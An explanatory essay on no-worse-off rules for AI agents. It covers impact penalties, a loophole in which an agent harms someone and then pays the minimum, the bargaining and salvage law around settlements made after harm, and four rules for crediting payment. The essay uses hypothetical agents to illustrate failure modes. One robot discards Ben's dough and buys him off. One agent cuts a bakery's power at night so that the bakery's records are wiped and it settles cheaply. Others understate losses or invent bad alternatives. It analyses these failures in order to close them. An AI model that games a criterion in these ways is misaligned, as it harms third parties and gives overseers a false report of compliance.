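# When an AI agent may count compensation: prior consent, neutral valuation, escrow and irreversible harm

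## No-worse-off rules and the payment loophole

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, spending money or moving objects with a robot. A no-worse-off criterion forbids the agent any action that leaves an affected person worse off than a stated baseline, such as the state of things before the agent acted. People hold one another to similar rules and usually allow payment to make up for harm. A builder who cracks a neighbour's window and pays for a new one has, on most accounts, left the neighbour no worse off. But if an agent may do the same on its own judgement, it can harm someone, offer a payment that the victim by then needs badly enough to accept, and report that it kept the rule. The designer therefore has to decide separately when an agent may credit a payment, that is, count it towards satisfying the criterion.

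Designers want a rule of this kind because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on agents that learn from numerical rewards, repeats two stock examples. One robot breaks a vase that stands on its shortest path. Another, sent out for coffee, kills the customers in its way. The robots' objectives didn't cover vases or customers, so harming them didn't reduce the robots' rewards.

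Commercial developers have the same worry. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks the assistant to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to disrupt users and non-users as little as it can. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply is an offer to archive them, so that the user can get them back. Agents with much freedom need this restraint most. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details by themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

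A no-worse-off criterion directly addresses what matters about side effects, which is the harm they do to other people. A broader approach is to limit change of every sort. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes an agent that paints all cars pink while changing as little else as possible, in the hope that "have fewer side effects" is easier to teach than a complete list of bad effects. But this approach also limits changes that harm no one. Alamdari and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Amodei and others on this point: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

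### Baselines and impact penalties

"Worse off" has no meaning without a baseline for comparison. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot chef in a shared dormitory kitchen. Suppose the fridge holds half a litre of milk when the robot starts, the robot needs a cup of it, and a student will come in later for a glass.

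*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the available baselines. An initial-state baseline compares the outcome with the original half litre. This gives the robot a reason to keep the student away from the fridge, since the student's glass also changes the kitchen from its initial state. The literature calls this interference. An initial-inaction baseline compares the outcome with the kitchen as it would have been had the robot never acted, so only the robot's own cup counts against it. This is closer to what most people mean by harm, but it can encourage offsetting, in which a later action cancels the measured effect of an earlier one.

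A designer can also use as the baseline what would happen if the agent stopped acting from now on. This works badly wherever stopping is itself dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend crashes, so the crash becomes part of the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that the agent then incurs no penalty for causing damage that inaction would also have caused.

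Papers from 2026 add variants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) takes as its baseline the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and calls anything below it detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below that baseline without causing a catastrophe, so the paper needs a further reference value to express how bad a loss is. A no-worse-off criterion has no such scale, so knocking over the vase is enough to violate it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein's *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies software agents that share files. It requires that each action leave no party, other than the one it is supposed to help, with less reward than that party had just before the action. The paper offers this condition as an idealized design principle and does not test it.

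An impact penalty builds the comparison into the agent's reward. In the general form that Krakovna and her colleagues considered, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β·d, where d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline state and β sets how much that deviation matters. The designer must also choose d, which is no easier than choosing the baseline, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms and d must pick out the changes that people care about. Even then, the agent will still cause a heavily penalized change if it gains more reward from the change than the penalty takes away.

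Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a hard limit: they maximize total welfare subject to a floor for each person. One such floor requires that nobody fare worse than under a model that chooses at random. They computed results from the fitted preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without floors, some of these people were harmed under every method the paper compared. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, and tighter floors lowered it further. The researchers also concede that such floors concentrate power in whoever sets them.

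### A formula that penalizes negative change

The 2021 paper by Alamdari and colleagues contains the closest thing to a no-worse-off criterion in the form of a penalty. The agent acts first, alone, until it reaches a final state. Other people then use whatever world it has left behind. At that point the agent's reward gains an extra term:

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\cdot\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

Here s₀ is the starting state and s' the final one. V is a value function, which gives the total future reward someone can expect from each state. The agent does not know exactly what others value, so it works with a set of possible value functions, and P(V) is the probability of each. The set may hold one function per person, several guesses about a single person, or functions that each represent several people. The min operation takes the smaller of the starting and final values, so a fall in someone's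 prospects lowers the sum but a rise does not increase it. The coefficient α₂, called a "caring coefficient" in the paper, sets the weight of the whole term against the agent's own reward, which has the coefficient α₁. A discount factor γ also multiplies the term.

In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, several agents want to play with a doll, and they lose one point for every step they take towards it. When its reward includes the others' average prospects, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of them. Under the formula above, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

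Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen with a robot. Each has one value function with P(V) = ½, and both values are 10 when the robot starts. The robot can save time by throwing out the dough that Ben has left to rise. It gains 8 points by doing this, and Ana's value rises to 16 because the kitchen is free early, but Ben's falls to 4. The robot can then leave Ben a cooked meal, which lowers its own score by 1 point and is worth 6 under Ben's value function. Let α₁ = γ = 1 and α₂ = 2.

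| What the robot does | Ana's final value | Ben's final value | Sum in the formula | Robot's own reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dough alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Throws it out | 16 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| Throws it out, then leaves a meal | 16 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 27 |

In the middle row, the min keeps Ana's gain from hiding Ben's loss. A plain average of their final values would be 10, the same as at the start, but the formula gives ½·10 + ½·4 = 7. The robot still does better by throwing the dough out than by leaving it, because the weighted penalty of 6 is smaller than the 8 points it earns.

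The bottom row shows the loophole. The sum returns to 10, its value when nobody touched the dough, and the robot's best plan is to do the damage and then pay for it. It has no reason to pay more than the minimum, since min doesn't count anything above 10. Alamdari and colleagues remark in passing that the best solution for the agent might still involve causing harm and "doing just enough good to counterbalance" it.

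### Harmed and then paid

Any test that takes only the final state as its input has this fault, because it must give the same verdict on two histories that end in the same state. "Never harmed" and "harmed, then paid" can be two such histories. The final states need not be physically identical. Ben with his dough and Ben with a meal in its place are different states, but the formula gives them the same score if V assigns them the same value.

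Penalizing the agent at each step does not by itself help. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty on each step's change in distance from the baseline. When the dough goes into the bin, Ben's distance from the baseline rises by 6 and the agent loses 6 points; when the meal appears, the distance falls by 6 and the agent gets the points back. Naiff and Goel note that the total depends only on how the final state compares with the baseline, because the intermediate terms cancel. The floors of Wojtowicz and colleagues have a related gap. They apply to each person's average welfare over all the decisions the model will make, so a person can lose on some decisions, gain on others and stay above the floor.

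The condition that Choudhury and colleagues propose does better here because it examines each action alone. Throwing out the dough fails the condition, whatever follows. But an agent could bundle the harm and the payment into a single action, because their model lets one action change several things at once. The condition also rules out exchanges nobody would object to, such as Ben selling his dough for a meal he would rather have. So it seems too strict to refuse all credit for payments, and far too lax to grant it whenever the final numbers are level.

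Whether they end up no worse off also depends on who supplies V. In the example, the robot put Ben's loss at 6. Suppose Ben was baking for his sister's birthday and would have put it at 9. He then ends at 7, three points below where he began, while the robot's calculation still shows him no worse off. Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, though they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They warn that with the wrong functions, one may believe a policy sustains people's wellbeing when it does not. They are concerned with honest mistakes, but an agent that earns more when it estimates a lower loss also has a motive to underestimate.

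Timing matters as much. An estimate made before the harm measures what the dough was worth to Ben while he had it. An estimate based on what he accepts afterwards, when he is hungry and has no dough, doesn't measure that and may reflect only how little choice he has left. The timing of the baseline matters too. If the comparison begins after the dough is gone, Ben starts at 4, and he counts as better off once he gets a biscuit.

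Economists have long distinguished compensation that someone pays from compensation that someone could pay. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses, so any losers must actually receive enough to make up their loss. The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A factory that gains 100 and costs its neighbour 60 passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even if it pays nothing, but it passes the Pareto test only if the neighbour gets at least 60. A no-worse-off criterion is a Pareto test, but it can still count merely possible compensation if one V stands for several people. If a single function averages Ana and Ben, the average is 10 both before the robot acts and after it has thrown out the dough, even though Ben gets nothing.

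### Four rules for crediting a payment

Four rules, taken together, would close the loophole without banning payment:

1. Prior consent: a payment counts if the affected person agreed to the act and its terms beforehand, while a refusal would still have prevented it.
2. Neutral valuation: without such an agreement, a payment counts only if it covers the loss as someone independent of the agent estimates it from the victim's position before the harm.
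3. Money secured in advance: a payment that rests on such an estimate counts only if the agent's operator put enough money beyond its own reach before the agent acted.
4. No credit for uncompensable harm: no payment counts for a harm that would leave the victim worse off whatever the sum.

These proposals come from several fields. The idea behind prior agreement comes from the philosophy of consent, and much of the thinking about valuation and about losses that money cannot repair comes from the law and economics of remedies. The requirement to secure the money resembles the escrow systems that engineers built for software agents in 2026, in which a third party holds funds until fixed conditions are met. The penalty formulas come from machine learning. Nobody appears to have published the four rules together or tested whether an agent that follows all of them behaves as intended.

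## Why acceptance after the harm proves little

Letting the victim decide whether a payment is enough may not keep an agent from underestimating the loss if the victim decides after the harm. Ben can't get his dough back by turning down the meal, so his post-harm acceptance, meaning his agreement to a payment once the harm has happened, shows only that he prefers the meal to nothing. He might not have given up the dough for it. This is true even if he tells everyone that he and the robot are even, although it then seems presumptuous for anyone else to insist that he is worse off.

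### The price before and after a power cut

Suppose an AI agent manages building works for a property company. The company, as the agent's operator, will gain 50,000 dollars if the agent cuts a neighbouring bakery's power for a week. The bakery's reservation price, the smallest payment for which it would agree to bear the loss, is 12,000 dollars. These figures are invented, and for simplicity both sides know them.

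If the agent asks beforehand and the bakery refuses, the line stays up. The bakery won't take less than 12,000 and the operator won't pay more than 50,000, so any deal falls in between. If the operator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers 12,000 and the bakery breaks even. If the two sides split the joint gain of 38,000 equally, the price is 31,000 and each gains 19,000.

Now suppose the agent cuts the line first and negotiates afterwards. The bakery has already lost 12,000. It could sue, but would win only 10,000 because it cannot prove the whole loss, and legal costs and delay would reduce that to 2,000. The lawsuit would cost the operator 15,000, including its own lawyers. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between 2,000 and 15,000 to a lawsuit. If the operator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it now offers 2,000, and an equal split gives the bakery 8,500.

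| | Deal before the cut | Settlement after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's position if talks fail | 0 | −10,000 |
| Operator's position if talks fail | 0 | +35,000 |
| Possible prices | 12,000 to 50,000 | 2,000 to 15,000 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it price | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Bakery / operator at that price | 0 / +38,000 | −10,000 / +48,000 |
| Equal-split price | 31,000 | 8,500 |
| Bakery / operator at that price | +19,000 / +19,000 | −3,500 / +41,500 |

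The first two rows show what economists call the disagreement point, meaning the outcomes the two sides get if they fail to agree. Each side compares an offer with its own outcome there. The agent changed both outcomes by cutting the line. The operator already has its 50,000 and risks only the cost of a lawsuit, while the bakery has lost 12,000 and has only a claim that is expensive to pursue. The bakery accepts 2,000 or 8,500 because each is at least as good as suing, and it ends up 10,000 or 3,500 short.

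A formula shows which quantities set the price. Let G be the operator's gain, r the bakery's reservation price, v what the bakery would net from a lawsuit and c what the lawsuit would cost the operator. Let λ be the share of the joint gain that the bakery obtains by bargaining, which is 0 under a take-it-or-leave-it offer and ½ under an equal split. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = r + \lambda\,(G - r), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = v + \lambda\,(c - v)$$

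The bakery's reservation price does not appear in the second formula. If another bakery loses 30,000 because the power cut ends its contract with a hospital, but can prove no more in court than the first, its v and c are the same, so it accepts the same settlements. Someone who sees only the signed agreement cannot tell which of the two bakeries signed it. They can infer only that a lawsuit was worth no more to the bakery than the settlement.

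If the bakery agrees to a price before the power cut, its agreement also supports the inference that the price was at least as good as what refusal would have brought. Refusal would then have brought an uninterrupted power supply, which is the baseline for a no-worse-off criterion, so the earlier agreement is evidence that the bakery would be no worse off. After the cut, nobody can offer the bakery that baseline, so its choice is not evidence of how the payment compares with it.

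Some settlements do fully compensate the victim. Here any price from 12,000 to 15,000 would, but to get even 12,000 the bakery would need more than three quarters of the 13,000 at stake in the negotiation. If courts awarded the full loss immediately and at no cost, v would equal 12,000, and acceptance would again show that the bakery had recovered what it lost. How much an acceptance proves therefore depends on the remedy the victim gives up by accepting, and an agent can make that remedy worse.

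### Choosing harms that weaken the victim

Suppose an agent that plans ahead must earn as much as it can for its operator, under a rule that anyone it harms must accept a settlement. It predicts that asking first would earn the operator 38,000 or 19,000, depending on the bargaining. Cutting first would earn 48,000 or 41,500, and the bakery would still accept a settlement. So the rule, which its designers meant to protect people like the baker, gives the agent no reason to ask.

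The agent can leave the operator with even more money by lowering v and c. Suppose it can cut the power at noon or at night, and a cut at night would also wipe the day's sales records before the bakery's computer backs them up. The bakery's loss would then rise to 15,000. Without the records, the bakery could expect only 500 from a lawsuit (v), and the operator's expected cost (c) would fall to 6,000. The settlement would drop to 500 under a take-it-or-leave-it offer or 3,250 under an equal split. The operator would keep 49,500 or 46,750, more than after a cut at noon, and the bakery would end up 14,500 or 11,750 short. The agent chooses night because the settlement costs less, even if it has no wish to hurt the bakery and nobody told it to destroy evidence.

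Other plans have the same effect. The agent could cut the power just before wages are due, when the bakery is least able to wait for a court. It could instead harm a poorer neighbour who has no lawyer and would settle for less, without having to weaken anyone's bargaining position.

People do this to one another too, and economists call it contractual holdup. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, uses the term for cases in which someone accepts very unfavorable terms because of a pressing need. In most of his examples the victim pays for help, whereas the bakery receives money for a loss, but in both cases one side sets terms for another whose alternatives are bad. In one example, a builder uses a needlessly expensive method that no other firm knows and then, halfway through the job, threatens to walk out unless the customer pays much more. A cruder case is *Baker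 v. Morton*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1870. Members of the Omaha Claim Club, in the Nebraska territory, tied a rope around a landowner's neck and dunked him in the Missouri River until he signed over his land.

Shavell is mainly concerned with incentives. If such bargains are profitable, people will put effort into placing others in need. Potential victims will spend too much on protection, or invest less in what someone could extract from them. The landowner might hire armed guards, or decide not to build a barn. By the same reasoning, a bakery that expects power cuts followed by cheap settlements might buy a generator it would not otherwise need, or put off buying a second oven.

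*Capps v. Georgia Pacific* (1969) is the closest of Shavell's examples to the bakery. A company owed a real estate broker a commission and threatened not to pay it, knowing that he needed money at once to stop his lender from foreclosing on his home. He agreed to take far less than he was owed. Someone who saw only his agreement would conclude that the smaller sum satisfied him.

Shavell's view of how courts should treat such bargains depends on where the need came from. If one party engineered it, he favours voiding the contract whatever the price, because nobody will go to the trouble of creating a need if the resulting contract can't be enforced. If the need came from something like bad weather, he thinks courts should refuse only excessive prices, because voiding every contract would discourage rescuers. An agent that cuts the power planning to settle cheaply has engineered the need,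 though its plan may be hard to prove. A designer can avoid having to prove it by never treating acceptance after the harm as proof that the victim is no worse off. A cheap settlement then doesn't help the agent meet the criterion, so the agent has less to gain from a victim who cannot hold out.

### How the law treats bargains made in distress

Courts have long dealt with this problem at sea. A ship in danger often has only one possible rescuer, so its master will promise almost anything. In *The Medina* (1876), a ship carrying 550 pilgrims struck a rock in the Red Sea and left them stranded. The captain of a second ship refused to take them to Jeddah unless the master promised him 4,000 pounds. The master agreed, but refused to pay once everyone was safe. The English Court of Appeal thought the sum exorbitant and awarded 1,800 pounds instead.

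*Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* (Lennox-King, 2007) traces the rules behind such decisions. Salvage, the rescue of ships and cargo in return for a reward, nearly always involves unequal bargaining. One nineteenth-century judge remarked that in a sense every shipowner accepts salvage under compulsion, giving up part of the property to avoid losing all of it. Inequality alone therefore doesn't invalidate an agreement, but under the test in *The Rialto* (1891), the court will refuse to uphold one if the sum was also exorbitant. Under the looser standard of an earlier decision, *Akerblom v Price*, courts were to disregard agreements that were "manifestly unfair and unjust".

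Article 7 of the 1989 *International Convention on Salvage* now contains similar rules. A contract may be annulled or modified if its terms are inequitable and a party entered into it under undue influence or "the influence of danger". It may also be annulled or modified if the payment is "in an excessive degree too large or too small" for the services actually rendered. This second ground does not depend on how the parties reached their agreement, so signing the contract does not settle whether the price was right.

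American courts have corrected both prices that were too high and prices that were too low. In *Magnolia Petroleum v. National Oil Transport* (1923), a towboat found a helpless barge and obtained a promise of 15,000 dollars for about a day's tow, when the normal rate was 500 to 600 dollars a day. The court cut the payment to 1,700 dollars. *Post v. Jones* (1856) is closer to the bakery's situation, because the party in trouble had accepted too little. A whaling ship had run aground, and other whalers took over her oil at a low price, which the court did not enforce. *The Elfrida* (1898) shows what a court looks for before upholding a bargain. The ship was aground but in no immediate danger, and those in charge of her considered several bids before accepting one for 22,000 dollars, payable only on success. The court upheld it.

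Shavell explains why courts look at the victim's need as well as the price. Suppose a tug charges 2,000 dollars for a short tow that normally costs 500. If the ship was not in distress, its owner could have looked for another tug, so the high price probably reflects something about the job, such as fragile cargo. If the ship was in distress, the owner more likely had no choice. The same price and agreement are evidence of different things because the owner's alternatives differed. The same holds for a bakery that accepts 8,500 dollars before its power is cut and one that accepts it afterwards.

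On land, courts intervene less readily. Lennox-King notes that English contract law gives no general relief against unequal bargaining power. To escape a contract for duress, the victim must show both compulsion and illegitimate pressure, and the court looks mainly at how the parties came to agree and less at whether the terms were fair. Shavell's impression from American cases is that courts rarely intervene over price unless it is far from the market rate. In *Goebel v. Linn* (1882), an ice supplier raised its price from 2.00 to 3.50 dollars after a mild winter ruined the ice crop, and the court enforced the increase. So a settlement of 8,500 for a loss of 12,000 might well bind the bakery. But a legally valid settlement doesn't prove that the agent kept its rule, because courts enforce many agreements that leave one party worse off than before the dispute.

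Lawmakers can also protect victims by limiting when others may approach them. Section 1136 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits unsolicited communication about a potential injury or death lawsuit before the 45th day after an airline accident. The ban covers lawyers and any potential party to the lawsuit, and protects injured people and the relatives of those involved. Congress originally set the limit at 30 days and lengthened it in 2000. Section 1151 of the same title lets the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, sue to enforce the ban.

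The provision does not explicitly mention settlement offers. The parallel rule for rail accidents, *49 USC 1139*, does, and the railroad company is expressly among those who must wait. Neither ban applies when the injured person or a relative makes the first approach, and neither provision covers whether a later settlement is fair. The bakery example suggests how a delay might still help, by giving victims time to learn how much they have lost and what a claim is worth before they compare it with an offer. But a delay doesn't restore the position they were in before the accident, and it may weaken them further if they are running out of money.

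### Letting victims settle without counting it as proof

This last point supports a serious objection to interfering with settlements. A bakery that must pay wages on Friday may do far better with 8,500 dollars today than with 2,000 after a trial. If nobody may settle with it, it ends up 10,000 dollars short instead of 3,500. The baker knows the business better than a judge or an AI developer, and may reasonably resent being told that the offer is too low to accept.

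In a related argument from 2004, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar held that if one party credibly threatens to break a contract unless the other agrees to pay more, courts should enforce the new terms even if the threat was coercive. Otherwise, they reasoned, the breach will happen and both sides will lose. Shavell accepts that this follows if a court can only enforce the new price or strike it down. But a court can also lower the price to a level at which the work still gets done, so the victim keeps the benefit of the deal without paying the holdup price.

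For the bakery, the equivalent would be a minimum settlement, and here the objection is strong. The operator will never pay more than 15,000 to avoid a lawsuit that costs it 15,000. If a law forbade the bakery to settle for less than the 30,000 it lost, the bakery would have to go to court, where it would net 2,000 instead of the 8,500 it could have had by settling. The settlement is unfairly low, but the law would leave the bakery worse off.

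A designer who refuses to count acceptance as proof does not face this difficulty, because the bakery can still settle, take the 8,500 and pay its staff. The agent must still report that it has not shown that the bakery is no worse off. Someone who can value the loss from the bakery's position before the harm would then judge how much of it the payment covers. The signature shows that the bakery took the money and, if it was well informed, preferred the money to a lawsuit.

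The baker consented to the settlement but never to the power cut. Lennox-King cites a maxim from the literature on contracts, that "a man cannot be treated unfairly with his own consent", but even if we accept it, it applies here only to the settlement. Respect for the baker's choice is a good reason to let the settlement stand, but it doesn't show that the bakery is as well off as it was with the power on. That is a factual claim, and it may be false even if the baker signed freely.

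Refusing to count acceptance can reduce what victims are paid. If the agent's operator would gain something from a signed acceptance, such as a clean compliance record, the bakery could charge for it. If the record is worth 5,000 to the operator, the most it would pay to settle rises from 15,000 to 20,000, and an equal split rises from 8,500 to 11,000. The bakery loses that extra 2,500 if its signature no longer earns the operator a clean record. But 11,000 is still less than 12,000, and with a take-it-or-leave-it offer the bakery would get 2,000 whatever the record was worth. A designer who wants agents to pay victims properly would do better to reward the repair itself, because a reward for the signature also rewards whatever led the victim to sign for so little.

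The law already lets people get help before anyone settles how much is owed. Section 1136 of the U.S. Code allows airlines to assist passengers and their families during the weeks when it bans unsolicited communication about lawsuits. At sea, most salvors work under Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract with no fixed price. As Lennox-King describes it, the ship's master accepts help at once, and arbitrators in London decide the reward afterwards. An agent's operator could likewise pay the bakery the 8,500 immediately as an advance, without asking it to give up its claim, and let an independent arbitrator decide how much more the operator owes.

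## Requiring agreement before the act

If the bakery had accepted a price before the power cut, that would have been good evidence that it was no worse off. The prior consent rule therefore lets an agent count a payment only if the affected person agreed to the specific act and price when refusing would still have stopped the act.

Suppose an AI agent schedules drilling for a construction firm whose site adjoins a recording studio. Mira, who owns the studio, can't record while the drill is running. Her reservation price for giving up an ordinary day of recording is 900 dollars. The agent wants to drill on Tuesday from nine to five and offers her 1,200 dollars, and she agrees. Whether the agent may count the 1,200 dollars as compensation depends on how it obtained her agreement.

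### What makes an agreement valid

In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) holds that "clearheaded and informed consent" can permit what would otherwise violate someone's rights. He grants that the phrase needs elaboration and that some cases may have no definite answer. An agent or its auditor needs a standard that is easier to check. The seven conditions below are a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set.

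The person who agrees has to be the one who bears the loss. Mira's landlord can't agree for her, and she can't agree for the string quartet that has booked the studio for Tuesday. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the example of Taney, who sells his land to a polluter and so lowers the value of his neighbour Marshall's land. The sale satisfies Taney and the polluter, but Marshall hasn't agreed to it. The agent may therefore count the payment to Mira only against Mira's own loss.

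Mira also has to know how the act is likely to harm her. Suppose the agent expects the vibration to put her piano out of tune, which will cost 400 dollars to fix, but mentions only the noise. Mira thinks her loss is 900 dollars when it is 1,300, so the 1,200-dollar payment leaves her 100 short. The agent should disclose the harms it expects and the less likely ones it knows of, with rough odds. It need not reveal what the firm stands to gain. That figure would help her bargain for more, but she doesn't need it to judge whether the payment covers her loss.

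If she says no, the drill must stay off. If the firm intends to drill on Tuesday whatever she answers, she is in the same position as a victim who negotiates after the harm, and may accept far too little. The agent should also treat silence as a refusal. Otherwise it could send the offer to an address she no longer uses and count her silence as consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick joked that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). He was writing about citizens' supposed agreement to be governed, but the point applies just as well to unanswered offers.

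Refusing must not leave her worse off than she was before the agent approached. Suppose the agent says that if she turns down Tuesday, it will drill on Friday, when her largest client is due and she would lose 3,000 dollars. She would now accept Tuesday for nothing, and would even pay up to 2,100 dollars to have the drilling then instead of on Friday. Her agreement shows only that she prefers Tuesday's drilling to Friday's, and she could still be worse off than with no drilling. The case is harder if the firm had planned to drill on Friday all along and was entitled to. If the baseline is what would have happened without the offer, Tuesday is an improvement. But someone should confirm the plan from records that predate the negotiation, because an agent could invent a bad alternative to make its offer look generous.

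An agent that makes no threats can still get someone to accept a low price by weakening their position first. Suppose that in spring it parks the firm's lorries across the studio's loading bay until musicians stop booking. By June Mira is short of money and would give up a Tuesday for 300 dollars. Refusing would leave her where she was the day before the offer, so the offer isn't a threat, but the agent created the need that lowered her price. Her position if she refuses therefore has to be compared with her position before the agent, or any other agent working for the same operator, first harmed her.

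If a recession had emptied the studio instead, 300 dollars might be a good offer. Lomasky, as Warren notes, reads John Rawls as implying a stricter view, that morally relevant consent can't exist between parties whose power is unequal in certain ways. A rule built on that view might stop a large firm's agent from dealing with Mira at all, and she would lose the 300 dollars she wants. It seems better to ask whether the agent or its operator caused her weak position, though the cause may be hard to trace.

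The act must also be the one Mira agreed to. If she agreed to drilling until five, the agent can't extend it to eight by adding three eighths of the price, because she may use the evening to record the choir that pays most of her rent. A clause in a building's terms of use that accepts "any disruption" shouldn't count as agreement either, since nobody can price a loss of unknown size. Mira could sensibly agree to a range, such as up to two days of drilling that month at 1,200 dollars a day. That agreement wouldn't cover a crack in her wall from the drill if nobody had mentioned the possibility.

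Finally, she should be able to withdraw until the drilling begins, because she may learn something new after agreeing. If a client offers her 5,000 dollars on Monday to use the studio on Tuesday, she can return the 1,200 dollars and take the booking. The risk to the firm is that Mira could wait until the crew is at the gate and then demand double, which is the holdup that Shavell describes with the roles reversed.

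A cancellation fee would discourage that, but it weakens the evidence that her agreement provides. Let p be the payment, r her loss as she now sees it and f the fee. She lets the drilling go ahead whenever

$$p - r \ge -f$$

so she may end up as much as f below her baseline. A fee of 200 dollars permits a shortfall of up to 200, and a strict no-worse-off criterion permits no fee at all. Ordinary contracts usually bind both sides well before performance starts, so this condition asks more of an agent than the law generally asks of people. A designer might reasonably accept a small fee, provided the agent reports the shortfall it allows.

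### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Calabresi and Melamed supply the standard vocabulary for comparing consent with payment. They call an interest that the law favours an entitlement, such as an entitlement to make noise or to have silence. The law must decide who holds an entitlement and then how to protect it. They distinguish three ways to protect it.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement by paying a value set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. An entitlement is inalienable to the extent that the law forbids its sale even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. All three rules can protect the same entitlement. For example, a property rule protects a house against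 a neighbour who wants to buy it, a liability rule applies if the government takes it for public use, and a rule of inalienability applies if the owner is drunk when he tries to sell it.

| Protection | Can the holder refuse? | Who sets the price? | Closest rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Yes | The holder and the buyer | Prior consent |
| Liability rule | No | A court or other public body | Neutral valuation, with the money secured in advance |
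| Inalienability | She may not sell even if she wants to | Nobody, since no sale is valid | No credit even for an agreed payment |

Calabresi and Melamed say that a property rule involves the least state intervention, because the state never has to work out what the entitlement is worth. Requiring consent gives an agent's designer the same benefit. Alamdari and colleagues left open how an agent could obtain realistic value functions for the people it affects. If the agent has to ask Mira, it needs no value function for her, and it gains nothing by underestimating her loss, because she can turn the offer down.

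The bottom row fits less neatly, because Calabresi and Melamed count rules that set preconditions for a valid sale as a form of inalienability, alongside outright bans. By their definition, the seven conditions are mild rules of inalienability, since Mira can't sell her Tuesday to an agent that has threatened her, even if she says she is willing. They partly explain such rules by self-paternalism, their term for accepting limits on one's own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. This may help explain why the law invalidates contracts that people make while drunk or under coercion, though they doubt it is the whole explanation.

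Refusing credit for uncompensable harm also differs from forbidding a sale. If no sum could make up for a death, a liability rule already rules out killing someone without consent, because nobody can pay enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a liability rule then has the same effect as a property rule. A designer still has to choose between a property rule, under which the person's own agreement would make the act permissible, and a rule of inalienability, under which it would not.

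### Nozick's case against paying without asking

Nozick discussed whether payment can replace consent in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, calls the proposal that it can "cross and compensate". Under this no-worse-off criterion, someone may deliberately cross another person's boundary without her consent if he pays enough to leave her, in her own view, no worse off than if neither the crossing nor the payment had happened. An agent following it could drill beside Mira's studio without asking and pay her 900 dollars.

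Nozick considered cross and compensate because he thought people have strong rights over their bodies and property, but a ban on every unwanted crossing of those rights would forbid far too much. Sobel imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If each itch were as hard to justify as taking someone's spare kidney, much of the world's economy would have to shut down. Cross and compensate lets polluters compensate people for the itch instead. It also lets a stranger push you out of the path of a bus and owe you nothing, since you prefer the result. But Nozick had three objections to applying it generally.

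One objection is that the person who crosses gets all the gains. Suppose the firm gains 5,000 dollars by drilling on Tuesday. Paying Mira exactly 900 compensates her fully and leaves the firm with 4,100. Nozick thought this division unfair and arbitrary. Sobel compares it to a market in which every milk seller must truthfully state the lowest price she would take, and the buyer pays only that. He finds the complaint reasonable but "easily cured", because a fair rule can require a larger payment. Splitting the 4,100 equally would give Mira 2,950 in total.

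The arithmetic works, but it depends on the firm's gain and Mira's loss, and the agent has a reason to understate both. If it reports a gain of 2,000 and a loss of 600, an equal split comes to only 1,300. Sobel acknowledges in a note that people may misrepresent their preferences or have unusual ones. He suggests that the debate may be about what makes an act an infringement, not about a procedure for use in the real world. This fairly defends the philosophical principle, but the designer of an agent still has to choose a procedure.

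Negotiation avoids the problem because Mira can reject a price without proving anything about her loss. But it doesn't guarantee her a fair share of the gains, because the firm may offer 900 and refuse to haggle, as the operator could with the bakery. If she accepts, her consent shows that she is no worse off, which is all the criterion requires, but Nozick's complaint about the gains still applies.

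Nozick also worried about the fear that would spread if people could harm others as long as they paid compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a policy that lets anyone break another person's forearm if they pay due compensation. Many people whose arms are never broken would still live in fear of it, and they would receive no compensation. If the law required payment for fear, people might owe money for frightening others without ever breaking an arm. Protecting the forearm with a property rule mitigates both problems.

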